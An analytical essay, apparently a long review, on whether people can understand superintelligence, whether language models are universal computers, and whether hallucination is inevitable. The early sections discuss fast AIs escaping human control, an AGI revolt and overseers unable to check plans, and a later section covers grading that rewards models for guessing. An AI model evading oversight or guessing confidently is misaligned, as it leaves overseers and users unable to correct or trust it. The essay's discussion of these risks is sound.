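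Deutsch gave a shorter version of the argument in a 2023 conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. After restating his physical argument that AGI is possible, Deutsch added that "the maximum it could possibly be is an AGI", because no program can exceed the abilities of a universal Turing machine. This conclusion doesn't follow. A program that plays chess at random and one that beats every grandmaster are both within that limit. The limit applies equally to all programs, so it doesn't show whether the human mind is near the top or the bottom of the range of abilities it allows.

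### Finite brains

Some critics in the online discussion object that brains, unlike true universal machines, have limited memory and can't run just any program. They argue that nobody can wipe a brain and reload it, and that people may be stuck with some built-in ways of thinking. A defender replies that we can create more memory whenever we need it. The defender also argues that if there were things we couldn't program ourselves to understand, some part of reality would be inexplicable, which repeats the argument against Rees and has the same gap.

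The reply about memory is better, but having information on paper isn't the same as understanding it. Einstein's pencil helped him because he could keep the important points in his head and reason with them. If an explanation had too many important points for anyone to keep in mind at once, people would need bigger minds, and more paper wouldn't help much. One critic accepts that slow, seamless improvements to their brain might eventually let them understand anything. But that future self might not be able to explain it all to the present one, just as an adult couldn't explain how a branch of abstract algebra bears on semiconductor physics to a kindergartner, who would have to grow up first. morningstar-daemon's *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that radical improvements would create a different kind of intelligence and so wouldn't show that human intelligence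 is universal. This seems too strict, since children don't become a different kind of being by growing up. Still, the argument is now about what people could become, and an AI might arrive long before they change.

Deutsch's remarks about chimpanzees suggest that being able to understand something in principle may be of little practical use. Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, asked him why a superintelligent alien might not find us as hard to teach as a chicken. Deutsch said that a chicken hasn't enough memory, but that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge of how to learn language and create explanations. Putting that knowledge there would, he said, take "some sort of nanosurgery", which would presumably be very immoral. So a chimpanzee could, in principle, become a person and learn quantum theory. This possibility doesn't help actual chimpanzees, whose survival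 depends largely on what people decide. If people needed equally delicate surgery to follow an AI's reasoning, then until they had it, they would be in much the same position relative to the AI as chimpanzees are to people.

### What people manage to learn

Patel's main objection was that people differ enormously in what they learn. He said that between 21% and 24% of Americans score at the lowest level on a national survey of adult literacy, and can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. This overstates the problem a little, as many adults at that level could do such tasks. But if these people couldn't have invented the theory of quantum computing, how can everyone be a universal explainer?

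Deutsch accepts that some people have brain damage that limits what they can learn. But if the problem affects 24% of the population, he says, it is "definitely" software, meaning what people know and want and how they have learned to think. He gives the example of Brett Hall, a populariser of his ideas, who would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents it, but he will never want it enough to go through learning it. When some of Deutsch's relatives were forced to migrate, they quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. On this view, someone who can't read a driving licence is like a person from another culture, who would have to learn much of ours before starting on quantum computing.

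Patel found it mysterious that people would choose to do badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs, and thought it simpler to suppose that they have less cognitive ability. He also said that the IQ scores of identical twins adopted by different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly the same as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch answered that the cause might be something nobody has thought to control for. For example, some feature of a child's appearance might affect how adults treat the child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that treatment might affect IQ. Identical twins would share the feature and so get similar treatment. Patel objected that parents in different families would have to respond reliably to a trait researchers have never identified.

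Patel has the better of this exchange, but the twin studies don't refute Deutsch's thesis.

 

Deutsch told Patel that software can be genetic too, meaning it is present at birth and can change later. People might therefore inherit better or worse starting programs and still all be universal explainers. In Walker's dialogue, Pinker also accepted that genes can act indirectly, for example by leading clever children to spend more time in libraries.

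Even if Deutsch is right that all these differences are in software, they are no smaller. Being able to learn Mandarin doesn't help Hall in a negotiation held in Mandarin if he hasn't learned it. By Deutsch's account, one universal explainer can develop quantum computing while another never learns to read a form, so two universal minds can differ enormously in what they can do. An AI with much better software than ours could be ahead of us in the same way, and its developers could copy that software to another computer in minutes, whereas people would have to learn it.

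### A year of thought in 32 seconds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and smarter than people by at least as much as people are smarter than chimpanzees. Deutsch's argument, if it works, rules out only a quality superintelligence whose ideas people could never understand. It leaves the other two forms possible, and Bostrom argues that any of the three could eventually build the others.

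Harris asked Deutsch about an AI that thought a million times faster than people but no better, which would do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that before the AIs had done 20,000 years of thinking, they would have done 10,000, and before that 5,000. At some point they would be only a year ahead, and "they would like to take us along with them." If they were five years ahead, people could still adopt their better ideas and argue them out of the worse ones.

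A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so AIs running at a million times human speed would be a year ahead after about 32 seconds and five years ahead after less than three minutes. If a person took one minute to reply to an argument, the AIs would wait the equivalent of almost two years. They might wait patiently, depending on their goals.

Deutsch also answered that before anyone can build machines that do this in minutes, there will be machines that take years, and that by then people will be able to attach the same technology to their brains. This is a forecast about the order in which engineers will solve two problems, and the theory of computation doesn't support it. Harris suggested that building a superhuman AI might be easier than connecting one to a brain, so people might even need the AI's help to make the connection. Deutsch thought this implausible but didn't say it was impossible.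 Add-ons also have a general limitation. Developers can speed up an AI by running the same program on faster chips, but a fast chip attached to a person's brain saves them work without speeding up the neurons that do the rest of their thinking.

Deutsch and Pinker agreed that an AI trying to improve its own hardware would need to run experiments, which take time however fast it thinks. To an AI thinking a million times faster than a human, a one-day experiment would feel like a 2,700-year wait. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could master all of science overnight. But people also have to wait for their experiments, and an AI could write software or plan a campaign without a laboratory.

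A much smaller advantage might be enough to put an AI beyond human control. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagined a copy of himself that ran a thousand times faster, mentally and physically, and said that nobody could control it, perhaps not even the US government. The copy would live through a year in less than nine hours. It would still have an ordinary human mind, so it would have no ideas that other people couldn't understand.

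### From understanding to safety

Deutsch told Harris that better programs would not be "qualitatively any different from us", that AIs would be people, and that it was "racist" to think them more dangerous than humans. One former believer in AI risk credits Deutsch with changing their mind, and Hall with later setting out the case clearly. This person had picked up the idea from Bostrom's book and the effective altruism movement, and thought for about a decade that AI was the greatest threat to humanity. They now hold that language models can't create new explanations, that a true AGI would be a person and a peer, and that a mind that surpassed us intellectually should surpass us morally too.

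None of these three claims follows from universality. The first is about particular programs, so researchers have to settle it by seeing what those programs do. The second is about what kinds of ideas an AGI could have, and beings capable of the same kinds of ideas can still be very unequal in power. Deutsch holds that every human is a universal explainer, yet throughout history some humans have conquered and enslaved others, usually with better weapons or larger numbers.

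The third claim is about values, and Deutsch defended something close to it against Pinker. Pinker thought an AI's goals were separate from its intelligence, so people could set it to find a cure for a disease without giving it any wish for freedom. Deutsch replied that a creative machine can't be obedient. He argued that nobody in 1900 could have known uranium would be a major source of electricity, so a machine built then to avoid thinking about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. He added that a creative machine has to choose between conflicting goals, and will get stuck unless it can revise its values. Pinker granted that an AI might need freedom to think about anything, but didn't see why it would need freedom to want anything. Even if Deutsch is right, a machine that can revise its values could end up with worse ones.

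Deutsch proposes raising AGIs as members of society. He says that people are "incredibly good" at this with children, and that at most one in 100 million or so becomes a serious danger to society. But human children grow up over many years among adults who are stronger and know more, so their record is weak evidence about minds that might go through the equivalent of a human childhood in ten minutes. Deutsch doesn't consider success guaranteed. He told Pinker that if AGI ever led to disaster, the most plausible route would be a revolt by AGIs that people had enslaved.

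Harris pressed Deutsch on whether any deep principle of computation or knowledge rules out a disaster with AI, and Deutsch said no. His claim that people could in principle understand whatever a superintelligence understands was about "what must be so", but he hoped for a safe life with AI only as something possible "if we play our cards right". He found it plausible that people would keep civilisation stable, and also plausible that they would fail.

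Deutsch may well be right that people can eventually understand any idea. If so, someone checking an AI's work could follow its reasons for a design or plan, given enough time and teaching. But if the AI had thought about the plan for the equivalent of a thousand years, they might have to approve or reject it long before they understood it.

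## The proof that language models are universal computers even before training

A person with enough paper can carry out any program, so the first step of Deutsch's argument is fairly safe. Several researchers have proved much the same thing about language models, with a growing string of text in place of the paper. These proofs don't show that the models can do anything a computer can in practice, or that better prompts or better training will fix whatever they still get wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, takes one such proof as a sign that there is "no fundamental reason" why these models couldn't keep track of a changing situation, but adds that what is possible in theory may be neither easy nor efficient.

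In January 2026, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans proved in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that small, untrained neural networks with random weights can be universal computers too. An untrained language model produces gibberish, so if it is universal, universality can't distinguish a capable model from a useless one.

### A string of text as memory

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. In a loop called autoregressive decoding, a simple program picks one, appends it to the string and runs the model again. The model's context window limits how many tokens it can process at once, so on its own the model has a fixed amount of memory and can't match a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape.

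One way around this limit is to keep the string outside the model and slide the window along it. The model reads a few tokens at the front, its output goes on the end, and the window moves forward. The logician Hao Wang introduced such systems, called Lag systems, in 1963.

A Lag system has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. In the version used here, at each step the system finds the rule for the first two symbols, adds that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. If every rule just copies the first symbol, ABCD becomes BCDA, then CDAB, and so on. The string rotates, so every symbol eventually reaches the front.

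To imitate a Turing machine, the string also has to mark the symbol in the tape square the machine is scanning, and the rules have to be able to move that mark left or right. Moving it left is easy. When the second symbol is marked, the rule copies the first symbol with a mark added, and the next step copies the second symbol without its mark. For example, ABC\*D becomes BC\*DA, then C\*DAB\*, then DAB\*C, which moves the mark from C to B.

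Moving the mark right is much harder, because a rule sees a symbol and the one after it but not the one before. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) do this with several marks that travel leftwards around the circle at different speeds until one reaches the correct place. This takes about *n*³ steps on a string of *n* symbols.

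Some rules also have to output two symbols. A system that deletes one symbol and adds one at every step can never lengthen its string, and Schuurmans and colleagues prove that such a system isn't universal. A few rules that output two symbols are enough to remove this limit.

### Earlier proofs

The first proofs that neural networks can be universal computers assumed hardware that cannot be built. In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next, can be universal if their weights are exact to infinitely many digits. In 2019 Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved a similar result for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, again assuming unlimited precision. Both proofs used weights chosen to make the network universal, so neither applied to a model that anyone had trained.

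In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) added an external memory to an existing Google model without changing its weights. A short program fetched each instruction from the memory, passed it to the model and stored the result. The proof consisted of checking 29 cases, which cover every situation that can arise in a small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. The model's behaviour was brittle, and Schuurmans had to rewrite every "if-then-else" instruction as "if-then" because he couldn't get the model to follow the originals reliably.

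The surrounding program also contributed to the computation by interpreting the model's output. In 2024 Schuurmans and colleagues removed everything except the model and its string. They translated the same Turing machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and found a prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly. They also conjectured that a language model with random weights would almost certainly be universal.

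Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that many other proofs have a less obvious gap. These proofs let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the length of the input, so they use a different model for each length and don't establish that any single model is universal.

### The 1,857 rules

Lewandowski and colleagues use a slightly smaller Lag system, which imitates the same Turing machine with 1,857 rules over an alphabet of 249 symbols. All but 14 of the rules output a single symbol. A model that applies every rule correctly can run any program, because the rest of the procedure is just moving along the string. The proof therefore consists of testing the model on each rule.

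The researchers chose a version of Meta's Llama 4 with public weights because the Gemini model from the earlier proof was no longer available for anyone to check. They wrote each symbol as a pair of tokens. Then they ran an automated trial-and-error search for a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each input, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. The final prompt contains the entire list of rules. In each case, Llama 4 had to find two symbols in the list and copy out the answer beside them. With randomness turned off, it gave the right output in all 1,857 cases.

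The untrained networks had no such prompt. Lewandowski and colleagues gave three kinds of network random weights and froze them. One kind used attention, the central mechanism of transformers, one was recurrent, and one adjusted some of its own weights as it read. The researchers then trained two more networks, an encoder that turns each symbol into a list of numbers and a decoder that turns the lists back into symbols. They trained these until the frozen network gave the right answer, in this code, for every rule. With lists of 64 numbers, it succeeded for all 30 random starting points they tried with each kind of network. They allowed up to 20,000 rounds of training, but some runs needed only about 1,000.

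### How much the code and the string contribute

A network with random weights contains no information about the 1,857 rules, so all of it must come from the learned code. The code can easily hold that information, because it has 64 numbers for each of 249 symbols, or about 16,000 numbers, and writing down the outputs of all the rules takes only about 15,000 bits.

The code does only part of the computation, though. It translates one symbol at a time without access to the rest of the string, so it does not run the program itself, as the encoder for the waterfall would have to. The frozen network supplies a fixed but arbitrary way of combining two lists of numbers into a third. Training finds labels for the symbols that make this operation match the right table of rules. The result is impressive, but "universal before training" is a generous description because the network needs a trained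 code.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a similar experiment. The researchers left the transformers' inner weights random and trained only the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers and turn the results back into tokens. The transformers reached perfect accuracy on four algorithmic tasks, but did so reliably only when all of these tables were trained. One task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. Its trained embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained models, so they had picked up some of the problem's structure.

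The external string contributes more than the code. Each step needs only a table with 1,857 rows, which a few kilobytes of ordinary memory could hold without any neural network. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that even a 4-gram model, which predicts each symbol from the three before it, can imitate any Turing machine in this way, and so run any program, if it has an endless string to work on. The same model can't add long numbers on its own.

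Cui and colleagues show how much a system's computational power depends on the software that decides which tokens the model sees next. Some coding tools replace old text with a summary when the context window fills up, so the system has a fixed amount of working memory however long it runs. If the window instead slides along the string and the model adds one token at each step, the memory grows in proportion to the input. If the software can run Python programs, the whole system is universal regardless of the model.

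*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning first. But a system that combines such transformers with a memory, simple tools and a loop can be universal.

They also prove a limit for transformers with unlimited precision. Changing any one token except the last in an input of *n* tokens changes the output by at most a constant times (ln *n*)ᴸ⁻¹/*n*, where *L* is the number of layers. This bound approaches zero as *n* grows, so on long enough inputs the output can't reliably reflect a change to a single digit. But for a model with 60 layers, the bound doesn't start to fall until the input has more than 10²⁵ tokens. The bound therefore rules out universality in the strict sense, but it doesn't limit what a model can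 do with any text it will ever receive.

### Are all failures failures of prompting?

Other researchers have reported that language models can't plan, reason logically or correct their own mistakes. Lewandowski and colleagues reply that such failures "cannot properly be attributed to inherent computational limitations". A universal machine has a suitable prompt for every computable behaviour, so in principle one can blame any failure on the prompt.

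A language model can carry out any algorithm given a suitable prompt, at least if it has an endless string to work on. This refutes the view that predicting tokens is the wrong kind of process for this. But the same reasoning applies to an untrained network with its code, and to the cellular automaton Rule 110, which could play chess given the right starting row. Universality therefore can't explain why one model solves a puzzle that another gets wrong.

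The prompt may also have to contain the whole solution. To make Llama 4 plan a journey by the method in the proof, a programmer would have to write a route-planning program, translate it for the small Turing machine, and translate the result into the symbols of the Lag system. The programmer would already have worked out how to plan, and the model would only have to look up symbols.

Some behaviours require a long prompt. Prompts of *k* bits can specify at most 2ᵏ functions, so most yes-or-no functions of a 20-bit string need a prompt of about a million bits, as long as a list of all the answers.

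Even a short prompt can be practically impossible to find. For example, a prompt containing a small program and the secret key of a pseudorandom function would let a model predict that function perfectly, but if cryptography is sound, nobody could feasibly work out the prompt from examples of the function's inputs and outputs.

The right prompt may also be useless because the computation is too slow. In the 2024 construction, with a string of 1,000 symbols, moving the Turing machine one square to the right takes about a billion calls to the model. At a hundred calls a second, that one step would take nearly four months, and a program might need millions of steps.

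Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that suitable prompts can be long and hard to find, and that complexity limits what people can get from a model in practice. They use the word "programmability" for how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. In their view, training improves programmability but doesn't change what a model can compute.

This distinction is useful, but programmability then includes most of what people mean by capability. Lewandowski and colleagues describe training on human text as primarily shaping how people interact with the model. But when a trained model answers a one-line question about chemistry, it uses facts and methods that aren't in the question, all of which an untrained network would need in its prompt. So training provides much of the program, as well as making it easier to request.

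### Four models simulate 116 Turing machines

The Llama 4 prompt came from a search aimed at one particular list of rules. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (November 2026), Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler tested how well language models run arbitrary programs with a general prompt. They generated 116 random Turing machines with two, four or eight states. The tapes started with 8 to 64 symbols, and the machines were known to stop after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps.

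The prompt gave instructions for carrying out one step of any Turing machine in seven smaller operations. The model then received a particular machine and its tape. In each call, it carried out one step, explained what it was doing, and wrote the new tape. A run ended when the machine stopped or the model made its first mistake. Each model ran every machine twice, once with the whole conversation available and once with only the instructions and the current tape.

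Accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 steps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when it had the whole conversation, but from step 60 onwards, fewer than a quarter of its runs meant to last that long were still free of mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came second on the longer runs, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only Gemini and GPT-5.2 completed any runs of 128 steps, and only with the whole conversation. Lima and colleagues suspect that the earlier steps helped by serving as worked examples. Including them raised the average cost of a Gemini run from $0.61 to $1.71.

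Lima and colleagues write that Gemini predicted a correct step only about 25% of the time from step 60 onwards. This figure understates its accuracy on individual steps, because their measure counts a run as wrong at every step after its first mistake. If a quarter of runs complete 60 steps without a mistake, and mistakes are equally likely at every step, the model gets about 98% of individual steps right (0.977⁶⁰ ≈ 0.25). That would still be far too unreliable for a computer, because the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake would be about one in ten billion.

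These results don't contradict the proof about Llama 4, because Llama 4 had to handle only a fixed set of short inputs, while the models here had to apply the rules of an unfamiliar machine and copy out a long tape without error. Newer models or better prompts may well improve the results, since Lima and colleagues left most settings at their defaults and the best of the four models dates from June 2025.

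The experiment's software also includes an ordinary Python program that follows the same procedure. All four models could presumably write a program like it, and if allowed to run it, they could simulate all 116 machines without a mistake.

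## The proof that language models must hallucinate

A universal machine has a suitable prompt for every computable task, so the universality proofs suggest that no particular mistake by a language model is inevitable. Another well-known proof, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), seems to conflict with this. The paper argues that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design, training data or prompt. A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist.

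To define hallucination, they assume a truth function, which gives the one correct answer to every possible question and which some program can compute. They count any program that always finishes and outputs an answer as a language model. The model trains on one example after another, each a question with its correct answer, and there is no limit on the number of examples. It hallucinates unless, at some stage of training, its answers to all possible questions match the truth function's.

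### Three models and three questions

The proof uses diagonalisation, the method behind the halting problem. Suppose there are only three models and three questions, and that all the answers are whole numbers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 5 | **2** | 9 |
| Model C | 5 | 3 | **3** |
| Truth function | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom row is the diagonal with 1 added to each number, so model A is wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. Model C gets the other two questions right, but the proof requires only one mistake from each model.

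The same method works for an infinite list of models, as long as a program can generate the list. The truth function is computable because a program can answer question 1,000 by running the thousandth model on it and adding 1 to the output. One such list contains every program that runs in polynomial time, and Xu and colleagues say that these programs include all existing language models.

More training doesn't help, even though the training examples come from the truth function itself. The three rows could be stages of a single model: A before training, B after learning the answer to question 1, and C after learning the answers to questions 1 and 2. At each stage, the proof defines the correct answer to the next question to be different from the one the model currently gives.

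Xu and colleagues also prove a stronger version, in which every model makes infinitely many mistakes rather than at least one. Treat A, B and C as separate models again. This time, the truth function's answer to each question must differ from the answers of every model down to the diagonal. Adding 1 to the largest of those answers gives 5, 8 and 10. Model A is certain to be wrong about all three questions, B about the last two and C about the last one. C also happens to be wrong about question 2. If the lists of models and questions never end, every model is wrong about every question from its own position onwards.

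Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. They add that language models can't be used automatically for any safety-critical decision without external aids such as databases or human control.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof starts with a model and constructs a truth function that the model gets wrong. Real facts, such as those of chemistry or the dates of battles, don't depend on the model in this way. For any given computable truth function, some program by definition always answers correctly. The theorem rules out only a single model that could learn *every* computable truth function. Applying it to real systems requires assuming that the questions people ask could have any computable pattern of answers.

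The theorem also doesn't show how often mistakes occur. The infinitely many questions that a model gets wrong might all be longer than anything a person will ever type. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, points out that real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a model could in principle memorise all the right answers. Nobody could build such a model, for the same reason that nobody could build Aaronson's lookup table of conversations, but the objection shows that the theorem depends on there being infinitely many possible questions.

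The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the truth function gives some other answer. Xu and colleagues contradict this when they later write that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. They add that if a model answers any question it hasn't seen, it will hallucinate in some possible world. That is true, but it means only that the answer would have been wrong if the facts had been different, which is also true of anyone who answers a new question.

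The proof assumes only that language models are programs that always give an output. It applies equally to a pocket calculator, to the software in a car's brakes and, if a computer can simulate a brain, to people. If it were a good reason to keep language models out of safety-critical work, it would also be a good reason to keep out all software, and probably people too.

Xu and colleagues exempt models that use databases, search engines or calculators from their result, because these tools supply information about the truth function beyond the training examples. The exemption makes sense for a source that reports the truth function's answers. But a calculator is a program, so a model that uses one is still computable, and the proof applies to it too.

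### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem and prove that it is compatible with an error rate as close to zero as anyone wants. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users will get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

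The result holds for any truth function, even one that no program can compute. It requires enough training examples with acceptable answers, drawn from the same source as users' questions. In the proof, the model memorises every question it has seen, along with its answer, and outputs nothing for any other question. With enough data, users almost never ask a question that the model hasn't stored.

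"Enough" is an enormous amount, since there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without any assumptions about what language is like, every method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the questions. So they haven't shown how to build a reliable chatbot, and don't claim to. They argue that when hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm, because the diagonal argument would also hold for a model that almost never made a mistake.

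### Training statistics

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain real hallucinations better in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They first consider base models, which have learned to predict a large body of text but have had no further training as assistants. They compare producing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

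error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The error rate is how often the model produces falsehoods, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when falsehoods greatly outnumber truths, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. Ordinary training on text tends to make δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

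The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each leads to falsehoods in the model's output. If it accepts a false statement, the model has given that statement a probability above the threshold and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects true statements, the model has given them less probability than they have in the training text. A calibrated model has to put the missing probability on other statements below the threshold, and almost all of those are false.

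Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how likely the next item is to be new.

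Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a version of this that did not include prompts or "I don't know" answers. They found no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that appear several times in the training data, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) analyses cases in which the prompt supports one answer but a model can be misled towards another because it is more common in the training data.

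Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

Unlike the diagonal argument, this account predicts which questions will lead to hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues also describe a clear exception, a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The system never hallucinates in the ordinary sense. Their bound doesn't rule it out because it is badly calibrated, and says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text. They conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models".

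### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train base models further before releasing them, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think hallucination persists largely because of how the field grades its models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Web search helps, but if the search finds nothing, this grading still rewards a guess.

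"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target in each question. For example, the instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a mistake would lose nine. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9.

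### Other arguments for inevitability

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, repeat the diagonal argument and add some others. (Their proof of the version with infinitely many errors has a slip. It chooses which model to contradict on question *k* by calculating *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always *k*, so it contradicts each model only once.)

One of the additions uses the halting problem. Suppose a model answers yes or no whenever someone asks whether a program will stop, and makes only finitely many mistakes. A programmer could correct those mistakes with a finite list, and the corrected model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So the model must make infinitely many mistakes.

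This is a better argument than the diagonal one, because the truth function isn't constructed to make the model fail. Whether a program stops is a question people really do ask chatbots, for example about a loop in their code. But the argument works only if the model must answer yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a model either refuses to answer, which reveals its incompleteness, or eventually hallucinates. A model that refuses is incomplete, as every program must be on this question, but it hasn't said anything false.

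They also argue that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, and that learning such facts takes at least as many examples as there are facts. Both points are right, and they matter more in practice because people do ask about obscure dates and names. But these points limit how much a model can know, and a model that lacks a fact can still answer that it doesn't know.

Bowen Xu rejects the diagonal argument but still thinks hallucination is inevitable, because an intelligent system has to work in an open world, where the future may not resemble the past. He gives Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that expects to be fed every day and is right until the day it is slaughtered. A second model that checks the first one's answers would face the same problem, since it would also meet cases unlike any in its training. He also doesn't accept "I don't know" as a general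 solution, because a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* ought to be able to work out 1 × 2, even if nobody has told it the answer.

He is right that anything that goes beyond its evidence will sometimes be wrong, and that this applies to people too. But some people are much better than others at recognising when they are guessing, and nothing in his argument rules out a model being good at it.

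### Measured guessing rates

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the firm's test, which consists of difficult factual questions that models must answer without tools or supporting documents. The current version has 3,000 questions. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of questions it answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, answered partially or didn't answer.

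According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026 the hallucination rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The calculation leaves out every question a model got right, so this doesn't mean that 11% of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers are wrong. The questions are also much harder than most of what people ask.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' board, at 1%. A program that refused every question would score 0%. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of only 46. Out of 100 questions, that implies about 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 that it didn't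 fully answer, for a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its figures imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

The diagonal argument applies to all these models equally, so it can't explain why some guess so much more than others. Differences in knowledge don't explain it either, as two versions of Google's Gemini show. The Decoder reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the original test. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Yet Artificial Analysis found that accuracy barely changed, from 56% to 55%. Google had evidently changed how readily the model guessed, though it isn't clear from the scores how.

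This fits Kalai and colleagues' view that guessing depends heavily on what developers reward. Artificial Analysis (2025) warned when it launched the test that grading without penalties encourages models and the companies that train them to attempt every question. The firm's main index of model quality now weights accuracy on this test at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%, so a developer can lose points if its model guesses too freely.

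## The argument that AI agents cannot do or check complex tasks

The diagonal argument about hallucination would hold even for a model with unlimited computing time. In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and Varin Sikka of Stanford University base their argument on limited time instead. They conclude that a language model facing a hard enough computation "will unavoidably hallucinate", and that the same is true of AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with little or no supervision.

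Sikka and Sikka base their argument on the amount of computation a model does. Suppose a model reads N tokens and represents each one by a list of *d* numbers. Its attention mechanism compares every token with every other, which takes about N²·*d* operations. This number depends on the length of the input, not on how hard the question is. They ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on prompts of 17 tokens. One prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy, and another for a number whose square is four times its double minus twelve. Every 17-token prompt took exactly 109,243,372,873 operations. They argue that a model can't correctly do any task that needs more than about N²·*d* steps.

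One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is listing all *n*ᵏ strings of *k* tokens from a set of *n*. Another is multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or tables of numbers, which takes *n*³ multiplications by the method taught in school. In the last, one agent checks another's claim to have found the shortest round trip through 20 cities. They argue that the checking agent couldn't verify this because it would have to compare the route with about 10¹⁷ candidates.

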